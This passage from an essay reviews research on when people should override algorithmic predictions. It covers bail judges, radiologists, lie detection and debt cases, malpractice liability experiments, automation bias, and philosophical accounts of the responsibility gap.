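The best-known attempt to get round this is a 2018 study of bail decisions by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was known, and had an algorithm choose some of them to detain as well, until the overall release rate fell to that of a stricter judge. They could then compare the algorithm with the stricter judge without guessing any outcomes, as long as the judges had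 seen similar defendants. The algorithm did substantially better than the judges. But the judges had never used the algorithm, so the study could not show what happens when a judge sees its recommendation and rejects it.

### Judges who override a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city's tool gives each defendant one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest, then recommends release or detention. Judges can overrule it and often do. By law, bail judges there may consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas a sentencing judge might depart from a risk score for reasons of retribution or mercy. This makes bail an unusually good test of whether human overrides improve on a tool's predictions.

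A judge may also override the tool because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. To avoid counting that as an error, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. A judge who keeps the algorithm's ranking of defendants and only moves the threshold for release would have the same rate as the algorithm, so the rates differ only if she ranks defendants differently.

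To estimate the outcomes that nobody saw, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that the court assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so all judges get similar defendants. The numbers in this example are invented, but the method is theirs. Among defendants whose risk scores are below some cutoff, judges who release 70% see 10% of those they release misbehave, judges who release 80% see 12%, and judges who release 90% see 14%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone in the group gives 16%. This is an estimate of the algorithm's misconduct rate, because the algorithm would release everyone below the cutoff. They repeated the estimate for many cutoffs to match each judge's release rate.

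The conclusions depend on this extrapolation. When Angelova and colleagues assumed only that the detained defendants would all have behaved well or all have behaved badly, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. However, they got similar results when they extrapolated in several different ways and when they used different definitions of misconduct.

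On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have lowered misconduct by choosing their overrides at random.

Those better judges were not more experienced than their colleagues, and their politics and demographics were similar, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight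 to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which someone had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

This suggests that knowing a tool's reasons isn't enough to make people good at overriding it. The city's tool was a points system, and the judges had training in how it worked and a report listing every factor that went into a defendant's score. They had much more to go on than a radiologist with an unexplained flag, but most of them still chose their overrides badly. The study doesn't show whether an opaque tool would have made them worse at overriding or more cautious about it.

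The evidence also counts against the idea that everyone has the same duty to defer. A rule against overrides would have improved the decisions of nine in ten judges and made the others' decisions worse. A judge who knows nothing about her own record should assume that the rule would probably improve her decisions. But a court could measure each judge's record, and it would then be odd to give both groups the same instructions.

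Angelova and colleagues cite findings from other fields. Managers who often overruled a hiring test hired worse employees, and many doctors who departed from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

### When a person makes the system worse

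*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Brodeur and colleagues' preprint includes an example of the second pattern, from an earlier study of six written cases. Physicians with ordinary resources had a median score of 74%. Those who could also use GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored only 76%, even though GPT-4 scored 92% on its own.

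Loconte and colleagues found a similar loss in lie detection. They asked 373 members of the public to judge whether short personal stories, such as an account of a car accident or an operation, were true. Each story came with a verdict that participants believed was from an AI lie detector. The researchers had made up the verdicts so that either 89% or 54% were right, and they told participants which accuracy to expect. Participants with the more accurate detector reached an AUC of 0.76, but would have reached 0.90 by always following it. (AUC measures how well judgments separate true stories from false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) With the less accurate detector, both the participants and the detector were close to chance.

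Participants departed furthest from the detector's verdict when it was confident, especially when it was confident that someone was lying. The answer format may explain part of this. Participants and the detector used the same sliding scale, so anyone who ignored the detector and stayed near the middle would end up further from its more extreme verdicts. That wouldn't explain why participants resisted verdicts of lying so much more than verdicts of honesty. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people presume honesty by default and dislike the social consequences of calling someone a liar. Participants who rated their own ability highly also departed further from the detector's verdicts.

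Outside the laboratory, some of this reluctance would have been reasonable, since a false accusation may be worse than a missed lie. But the AUC doesn't depend on where a person draws the line between "true" and "false". Its drop means that the participants ranked the stories less well than the detector had, which extra caution about accusing people can't by itself explain.

### When a person makes it better

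Worledge and colleagues got a different result with debt cases. When someone doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, an American court can rule against them by default, but it is supposed to check the creditor's papers first. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case for this check. In an audit of 188 cases where the court had ruled for the creditor, 4% had defects serious enough that the creditor should have lost.

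The researchers built an assistant that says whether each legal requirement is satisfied and links its answer to highlighted passages in the files. They had 66 law students review cases, half of them with the assistant's help. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and took 25.9% less time than students without it. The table gives the share of correct answers on four of the seven requirements.

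| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of last payment is proved and recent enough | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt is proved | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address is proved | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Creditor asks for no more than the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study does show that keeping the students involved did little or no harm to the results, even though the assistant was better than they were on every requirement. The pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found would have predicted worse results than the assistant achieved alone.

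This is probably because the students could check the answers. If the assistant wrote that the last payment was on 4 December 2022, it also showed the relevant sentence from the file, which was much faster to read than searching 55 pages. Students still accepted some wrong answers that they would probably have got right alone, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. This is closer to Ferreira's "knowing conformity" than to deference, and a radiologist can't do it when a system flags an image without showing what it found. Worledge and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations in ordinary prose make people accept more wrong recommendations, while explanations that users can verify reduce the problem.

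Social workers in the United States often have only minutes to decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. In the field trial reported in *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) gave teams of workers access to an algorithm's risk score for a random selection of reported families. The score, from 1 to 20, estimated the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years, and it came with no passage for the workers to check. In a sample of 4,681, children whose cases came with access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The overall rate of investigation didn't change, so the workers must have made better choices about which families to investigate.

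The workers did not simply investigate the children with high scores. The algorithm used only past child-welfare records, whereas the workers also knew what the caller had just alleged. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score freed them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The score estimates how likely a child is to end up in foster care, but the workers also had to judge whether an investigation would help, and the children at highest risk aren't always the ones whom another visit would help most.

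Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This is weaker evidence than the fall in injuries, because they had to model what the algorithm would have done. Neither the law nor the agency would have let it decide a group of cases by itself.

### Why the results differ

Differences in who predicted better at the start explain much of the disagreement. In the lie-detection study, participants had an accurate detector and, like most people, probably little ability to spot lies themselves, so almost any departure from the detector was likely to be a mistake. Including weaker predictors can also reduce accuracy when all the predictors are machines. In Metaculus's summer tournament, the ten best AI systems almost tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 systems trailed them by 12 points.

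A weaker judge can still help if she makes different mistakes. In the earlier example of a system and two less accurate radiologists who all err independently, a majority vote would be right in 93% of cases, compared with 90% for the system alone. Both radiologists would be wrong in only 4% of cases. If they misread the same scans often enough to raise that to 7.5%, the vote would be no better than the system, and with any more overlap it would be worse.

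People's errors do overlap. In a cancer diagnosis experiment described in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people working without AI were right 68% of the time. Majority votes among them were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if their errors had been independent. Mixing people with machines may help more than adding people. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Nikolas Zöller and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) found that combining doctors' answers with those of language models gave better diagnoses of written cases than combining answers from only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tend to get different cases wrong.

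Zöller's doctors answered without seeing the models' answers, which may be why combining the two worked when advice so often fails. A doctor who sees the system's answer first may repeat its mistakes, and then her opinion adds nothing. If she resists, she has to decide by herself which of them is right, and the bail judges were mostly bad at that. When a fixed rule combines two independent opinions, nobody has to make that choice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also reports higher accuracy from combining independent human and AI judgements. But such a rule takes the final decision away from the doctor, and it can't use a reason that she didn't include in her answer.

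The remaining factor is whether people know something the system doesn't. The social workers did, and so did the best bail judges. Participants in the lie-detection study had only the story on the screen. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions alone did not make professional radiologists more accurate on average, but the result changed when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. The worse bail judges had extra information too, but they mostly made errors when they used it. To help, the information has to be relevant, and the person has to give it roughly the right weight.

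The radiologist who sees no bleed where the system flags one has fairly weak grounds for overriding it if she has only the scan. The system has the better record, she can't check its reasons, and the colleague she would ask may share much of her error. Her grounds are stronger if she knows about the contrast dye. In either case, the hospital could find out how good her overrides are. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. If the hospital recorded her readings in the same order and compared them with later scans, it would learn whether she improves on the system when she rejects its answer, and for which patients.

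## Whether blame and incentives push people to follow the system

A hospital can learn how good the radiologist's overrides are by recording her own readings beside the system's flags, but a patient's lawyer could use the same record against her. Some researchers suspect that professionals follow AI systems partly because disagreeing is risky for them, regardless of how accurate they think a system is.

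### How an override becomes dangerous

If the radiologist rejects a flag and the patient then collapses from a bleed, people may ask why she ignored a warning that turned out to be right, but only if the hospital kept a record of the flag. According to *Radiologist burnout* (2026), some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on their images.

A missed finding is hard to defend afterwards, even without AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin as observing that jurors struggle to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it for themselves. This is a form of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that something was easier to foresee than it was. An AI flag on file makes the miss even harder to defend, because it suggests that the bleed could have been found that day.

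Someone who follows a system that turns out to be wrong may be able to share the blame. *The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* tested this with scenarios about courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare in which someone's decision seemed biased. Participants held the person less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision, and a human adviser's contribution reduced responsibility by about as much. Not every experiment finds this reduction. People may also think that a judge who follows an algorithm has abandoned her duty to use her own judgment.

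The radiologist's mistakes also differ in how visible they are. Suppose that half of 100 scans have a bleed and, as before, that the system is right on 90% and she is right on 80%, with independent errors. The system will flag 13 scans on which she sees nothing, and 9 of those patients will have a bleed. If she rejects all 13 flags, she misses 9 bleeds, each with a warning on file. She is right about the other 4, but nobody is likely to notice. If she accepts all 13, 4 patients have a needless second scan, which patients rarely sue over.

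The doctor's own interests can therefore give her a different threshold for ordering a scan from her patient's. If she cared only about blame, her threshold would depend on how much more blame she would get for missing a flagged bleed than for ordering a needless scan. If a missed bleed is 19 times as bad as a needless scan for the patient but 199 times as bad for her, a scan is worthwhile for him when the chance of a bleed is above 5%, and for her when it is above 0.5%. Between those figures, she protects herself by ordering a scan that he would be better off without.

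Defensive medicine means ordering tests to protect the doctor. Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher at Brown University, describes the incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He says patients then endure the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone pays more for healthcare.

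### What mock jurors do

Baird, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested whether jurors would be harsher on a radiologist who disagreed with an AI system. In their experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that no AI was involved, some that an AI system had also missed the problem, and some that the system had caught it. Some also learned the system's error rate. Participants then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient. The table gives the results, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

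| What participants read | Sided with patient: brain bleed | Sided with patient: lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, but 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist disagreed with a correct system, they fared about 17 percentage points worse in the bleed case than with no AI, and 13 or 14 points worse in the cancer case. Agreeing with a system that was also wrong helped little, and in the bleed case the difference could easily have been chance. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that overriding a system attracts blame than that agreeing with one deflects it. Agreement seemed to help more when participants knew that the system rarely missed anything,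 presumably because a bleed that such a system missed must have been hard to see.

Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think of AI as magic and assume it gets everything right. Telling people the error rates corrects that assumption, and in the bleed case it removed the whole penalty for disagreeing with the system. But the 50% false alarm rate is a weaker excuse than participants seem to have thought, because half of the patients the system flags do have a bleed. If a radiologist who is right 80% of the time sees nothing on a flagged scan, and her errors are independent of the system's, the chance of a bleed is still 20%. That is four times the 5% threshold for another scan. It is understandable to forgive her for dismissing an alarm that is so often false, but her patient would still have been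 better off if she had taken it seriously.

In a follow-up published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 people judged the bleed case, again with an AI system that had correctly flagged the scan. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, she read it first without AI and then again with the flag. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when she read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when no AI was used, although the participants were different people.

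Reading the scan first without AI would also let the hospital measure how good her overrides are, so the same routine could protect her and improve her work. But in both versions she missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same brain damage. Participants may have been rewarding her for care that made no difference to the patient, and a hospital could adopt double reading mainly for legal protection.

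### Experiments on treatment

Earlier experiments suggest that the pressure also depends on what doctors normally do. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. Her doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

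Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023. They also asked 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table groups the average ratings from both papers by the dose the doctor gave.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI recommended it | Standard dose, AI advised against it | High dose, AI recommended it | High dose, AI advised against it |
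| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 sample of American adults, a doctor gained 1.22 points if the AI system had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose it was. In the 2023 sample, the gain was only 0.42 points. Samples can differ for many reasons, but the drop is large and suggests that figures from any one year may not hold in later years.

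When the system recommended the standard dose, every group thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. When it recommended the high dose, they thought accepting and rejecting were about equally reasonable, apart from a small advantage for accepting in 2020. So a doctor feels the most pressure to follow the system when it recommends what most doctors would do anyway. Based on these results, she has little reason to fear either choice when it recommends something unusual, which is where a better predictor might add most.

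### What these experiments leave out

The participants in all these experiments read a short story and answered on their own. A real jury would hear expert witnesses for both sides. Tobia and colleagues point out that one expert might favour taking the AI system's advice while another opposed it. Jurors would also deliberate together and perhaps look at the scan. Nobody knows whether the effect of a flag would disappear, persist or grow under these conditions.

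Most malpractice claims also end in a settlement. The experiments still matter for those claims because lawyers negotiate with a jury's likely decision in mind, but the experiments can't show how much a flag adds to settlement amounts or how often an override leads to a claim. Tobia and colleagues note that a doctor's risk depends on the chance of harm as well as the chance that a jury will blame her for it. If she is very confident that the system's advice would injure her patient, rejecting it could be safer for both of them.

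These studies also measure jurors' reactions, not doctors' fears, and a doctor can fear a lawsuit that she would win. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. What courts require of a doctor who uses AI is a separate question.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, looked for this kind of pressure in real decisions. When police in Kentucky arrest someone, a court officer phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the person must pay to get out of jail before trial. The officer can tell the judge whether a simple checklist rates the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not demand money from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but it made no recommendation for high-risk ones.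 The checklist didn't change, and a judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

Albright's model judge cares about her reputation. If she demands money and the defendant can't pay, she bears some cost for jailing him, but nobody can prove that she was wrong, because he never had the chance to misbehave. If she releases him without demanding money and he commits a crime, everyone can see her mistake. She therefore releases him without demanding money only when

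chance of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake < chance of detention × cost of detention

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released and a 50% chance of being unable to pay bail, and a visible mistake is 4 times as bad for the judge as detaining someone. If detention counts as a loss of 1, her expected loss is 0.8 if she releases him without requiring money and 0.5 if she requires it, so she requires it. If a recommendation to release him makes a visible mistake half as bad for her, the expected loss from release falls to 0.4 and she lets him go, even though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

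The Kentucky law offers a way to test whether recommendations matter only as information. If they do, the law should have had no effect, because judges could already hear the risk levels. If recommendations reduce blame, judges should have become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants but not high-risk ones. Results from about 131,000 cases matched the second prediction. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without a demand for money rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

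Part of that rise might have occurred because the law also required judges to discuss the risk level, which some had perhaps ignored before. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for marginal cases, those just below the cut-off for high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, whom judges could probably have recognised as low-risk without a checklist.

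This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without improving anyone's predictions. It is weaker evidence that fear of blame was the reason, because some judges may have thought they should do what the legislature wanted. Albright supports the blame explanation partly with anecdotes about New York judges who told their courtrooms that the law had forced them to release people, and about a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a low bail that didn't fit the defendant's risk assessment. In the paper's current abstract, Albright makes the more cautious claim that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

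Kentucky judges also often resisted the pressure. Even after the rise, they demanded money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The American Constitution Society (2018) measured the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial, which is a different measure because it includes people who paid bail. Full compliance would have raised that share by 37 percentage points, but it rose by 4, from 63% to 67%.

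### Bail judges before an election

If blame matters, judges should follow algorithmic recommendations more closely when more people are watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compared bail judges who were up for re-election with colleagues who were not. Just before the vote, the judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they went back to normal soon afterwards. The algorithm's accuracy can't explain this change, because it doesn't improve just before an election.

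Pretrial misconduct changed little, which suggests that the extra detention did little for public safety. But only 17 of the 55 judges were up for re-election, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect. It's also unclear how much the recommendation itself mattered. Voters might resent the release of a high-risk defendant even if no algorithm had assessed him, and a judge who feared this would detain more of these defendants anyway.

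Judges in this study also ignored much of the algorithm's advice. Over the whole period, they released 67% of the defendants it recommended detaining, according to the appendix to Angelova and colleagues' paper.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People may also follow a system without fear of blame, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. One small experiment helps to separate this bias from fear. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide which patients needed a follow-up scan. The first session had no AI, and in the others the researchers supplied results that they said came from an AI system, 12 of them deliberately wrong. Sometimes they told the radiologists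 that the results would stay in the patient's file, and sometimes that the results would be deleted.

Eight of the wrong results labelled a healthy patient's X-ray "abnormal". Without AI, the radiologists ordered needless follow-up for these patients 51.4% of the time. This rose to 80.5% when they thought the AI result would be deleted, and to 86.0% when they thought it would be kept. The other four labelled a cancer patient's X-ray "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI, 26.7% when they thought the result would be deleted and 33.0% when they thought it would be kept, though the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

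A wrong AI result alone added 24 to 29 percentage points to the share of cancers missed, and a permanent record added about 5 or 6 more, so most of the damage happened even when the radiologists expected no record. The experiment probably understates the effect of fear, because nobody could sue the radiologists over these X-rays. But the analysis covered only five radiologists and a dozen wrong results, so the exact figures are unreliable. Drawing a box around the suspicious area when the AI result was "abnormal" reduced the share of cancers missed to 20.7%, even with a permanent record. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on those X-rays and left more attention for the ones labelled "normal".

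Other people prefer human forecasters or decision-makers to algorithms even though algorithms generally do better, a pattern Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) describe in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*. They also count it as a softer form of aversion when people prefer humans without clear evidence about which is better. They argue that a desire for agency is one cause of aversion. The psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when avoiding them is the wrong choice.

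Tobia and colleagues found little sign that jurors are strongly averse to algorithms. Their participants gave the highest ratings to the two doctors who had accepted the system's advice, although in both stories that advice was wrong for the patient. Jurors with a strong aversion would have judged those doctors harshly. Aversion seems more likely to affect professionals, and it may partly explain why so many judges override recommendations despite the risk of blame.

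### Whether the pressure tracks accuracy

The pressure to follow a system depends to some extent on how accurate it is. The more accurate the system, the more often an overridden flag turns out to have been right, so overriding a good system is riskier than overriding a bad one. In the earlier example, the system that was right on 90% of scans flagged 13 where the radiologist saw nothing, and 9 of those patients had a bleed. If the system were right on only 60%, it would flag 22 such scans, and only 6 of the patients would have a bleed.

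But a jury would see only one of those 6 patients, and his case would look like one of the 9, because the system found the bleed and the radiologist didn't. The case wouldn't include the 16 false alarms that she correctly rejected. A lawyer could tell the jury about them by presenting the error rate, but the *NEJM AI* experiment suggests that jurors may draw the wrong conclusion from it. If nobody blames her for needless scans, she still has a reason to accept the worse system's flags.

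In Kentucky, the cut-off that legislators chose determined which way the checklist pushed judges. Legislators recommended leniency for everyone who scored below 14. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched how lenient judges already were, and that a cut-off of 2 would have suggested that the state wanted them to be harsher. The checklist would have been equally accurate with any of these cut-offs. Recommendations can also push towards detention. Albright cites a study by Hausman (2024) in which release rates at the US immigration agency ICE fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations, although it changed its algorithm's predictions at the same time.

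Automation bias may not correspond closely to a system's accuracy either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave these patients more doses and later judged the drug more effective for them. Physicians' beliefs about the system's reliability made no detectable difference.

The fact that colleagues follow a system, or that the radiologist feels nervous about rejecting its flags, is therefore poor evidence that the system is good. Pressure to follow a system might still improve decisions on average where people override it badly, as most of the bail judges in the earlier study by Angelova and colleagues did. It would do the most harm to the decisions of people who override well.

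A rule about records might reduce that harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes Sokol's recommendation that clinicians be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI system's advice with reasons beyond the system having given it, and that they write those reasons down. A radiologist who rejected a flag because a nurse had told her about the contrast dye could record that in a sentence. If she had only seen a blur and thought it harmless, she would have much less to write, and her override would be much more likely to be wrong. She would need a reason for accepting a flag too, so she could no longer protect herself just by agreeing.

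## Who is morally responsible when a prediction leads to harm

If a radiologist writes down why she accepted or rejected an AI system's flag, her colleagues can later see her reasoning, but they still need a standard for deciding whether she deserves blame. Mock jurors' verdicts can't serve as that standard, because people sometimes blame a person who did nothing wrong.

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for harm only if she knew enough about what she was doing and had enough control over it. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) add, in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, that ignorance or lack of control excuses her only if it wasn't her own fault. A driver whose brakes fail can't use his lack of control as an excuse if he never had them checked.

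An opaque system makes the knowledge condition harder to meet. If the system is right on 90% of scans, the radiologist knows that about one answer in ten is wrong, but not which one. She also has less control when the system is more accurate than she is. She can reject any flag, but she can't reject only the mistaken ones, and rejecting flags at random makes her reports worse.

### The responsibility gap

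In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could justly take the blame. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies what it does in normal use, so the operator can predict and control it. For example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

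A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower and one day leave an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lifts would perform better on average in the long run, but it couldn't have predicted that wait. Matthias concludes that people must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, where it seems someone should be blamed for a harm but no one had the knowledge and control that blame requires.

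Matthias's medical example is a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. He thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm if everyone knew the system's limits beforehand. He considers having a human expert check every diagnosis, but points out that the machine exists for places without one. The radiologist's hospital does have an expert, but she is less accurate than the machine, so checking its answers wouldn't tell her which ones are wrong.

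Matthias's argument is weaker for a bleed detector that doesn't change after a hospital installs it. Its developers can't say which scans it will misread, but they can estimate how many, and for what kinds of patient. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) doubt that learning machines created the responsibility gap. Bureaucracies and companies have long spread decisions among so many people that no individual is clearly to blame. AI involves more people in each decision, and its opacity makes it harder for any of them to foresee the result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four.

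| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the radiologist's hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A flag is wrong, and nobody could have known |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | She can't tell the patient why her report says he has a bleed |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A state hospital can't account for settings that a private vendor chose |
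| Active responsibility | People who know they should prevent harm, and are able and willing to | The developers and the hospital each assume that the other is looking for errors |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if designers and users can routinely excuse themselves, they will take less care, victims will be less likely to get compensation, and people may look for a scapegoat. Compensation is the easiest of these problems to solve without blaming anyone. Matthias, who was writing about culpability, notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Razmetaeva and Satokhina (2022), in *AI-Based Decisions and Disappearance of Law*, object that collective insurance pays for the harm but no longer connects it to the person who caused it, and they think law can't survive this. That seems exaggerated for innocent mistakes, where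 there is nobody to punish, but the objection is fairer when a fund lets a careless hospital pay and avoid questions.

### The radiologist's four possible outcomes

Suppose the radiologist's patient takes a blood thinner to prevent a stroke, and nobody can repeat the scan until morning. If she reports a probable bleed, his doctors will stop the drug overnight, and he might have a stroke. If she reports a clear scan, they will continue it, and a bleed could kill him. The system flags a bleed, but she sees none. On the earlier figures, the chance of a bleed is 69%.

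She might follow the system and be right. The doctors stop the drug, the morning scan shows the bleed and the patient recovers. Most of the credit for finding the bleed belongs to the people who built and tested the system. She deserves some credit too, because she reported a bleed she couldn't see, relying on the system because she knew its record was better than hers.

Or she might follow the system when there is no bleed, and the patient has a stroke in the night. Until the morning, this case was the same as the successful one. She knew the same things, had the same control over the report and made the same decision. If she deserved credit then, she can't deserve blame now for not trusting her own eyes. She could foresee that following such flags would harm some patients, since 31 in every 100 would have no bleed, but not that it would harm this one.

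The radiologist's ignorance could still be her own fault. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Babushkina imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal she can't see. A system with a high success rate tells her that it is probably a dog. She doesn't know that the system recognises wolves by the snow behind them, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow, so it may well mistake a wolf on grass for a dog. Babushkina argues that someone relying on AI, unlike someone acting with a gun to her head, remains free to look for relevant information and may be to blame if she doesn't. The radiologist can't find out what made the system flag this scan, but she could ask whether anyone had tested it on patients like hers. If she had ignored the nurse's message about the contrast dye, she would be at least partly to blame for the stroke.

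If she overrides the flag and is right, the patient stays on the drug and the morning scan is clear. But if her only reason was that she saw nothing, she was lucky and still did something wrong, like a drunk driver who gets home safely. Over 100 such nights, the same policy would leave 69 bleeding patients on a blood thinner. If she overrode the flag because she knew about the dye, she made a good decision and deserves credit.

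If she overrides the system and is wrong, the bleed grows and the patient dies. There is usually no responsibility gap, because she knew the system's record and could have acted on its warning. If she had no special reason to doubt the flag, she deserves blame, though arguably no more than if she had done the same thing and been lucky. If she knew about the dye, she made a reasonable mistake. If her hospital never told her how accurate the system was, much of the blame belongs to whoever should have told her.

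On this way of judging, blame depends on how good her reasons were when she signed the report, not on what the morning scan shows. Yet it would be strange if a stroke made no difference to what she should do next. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener agrees that the driver isn't to blame, but argues that he owes the parents an answer, which means acknowledging his part in the death, explaining what happened and telling them what care he took. He would wrong them if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. In Kiener's view, anyone who causes harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did everything the duty required.

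Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers don't recognise this as a kind of moral responsibility, but it fits the radiologist's case well. After the stroke, she should be willing to talk to the patient's family. Even without knowing how the system works, she can tell them that it flagged a bleed, that she saw none, and why she relied on it anyway.

### When following is always reasonable

If it is always reasonable for a radiologist to follow the system, then she is never to blame for following it. Over 10,000 scans, the system will give about 1,000 wrong answers, and none of the resulting errors in her reports will be her fault. On her own she would have made about 2,000 mistakes, so the patients are better off. They also have fewer people to blame, but this difference is easy to exaggerate because many of her own mistakes would have been innocent too.

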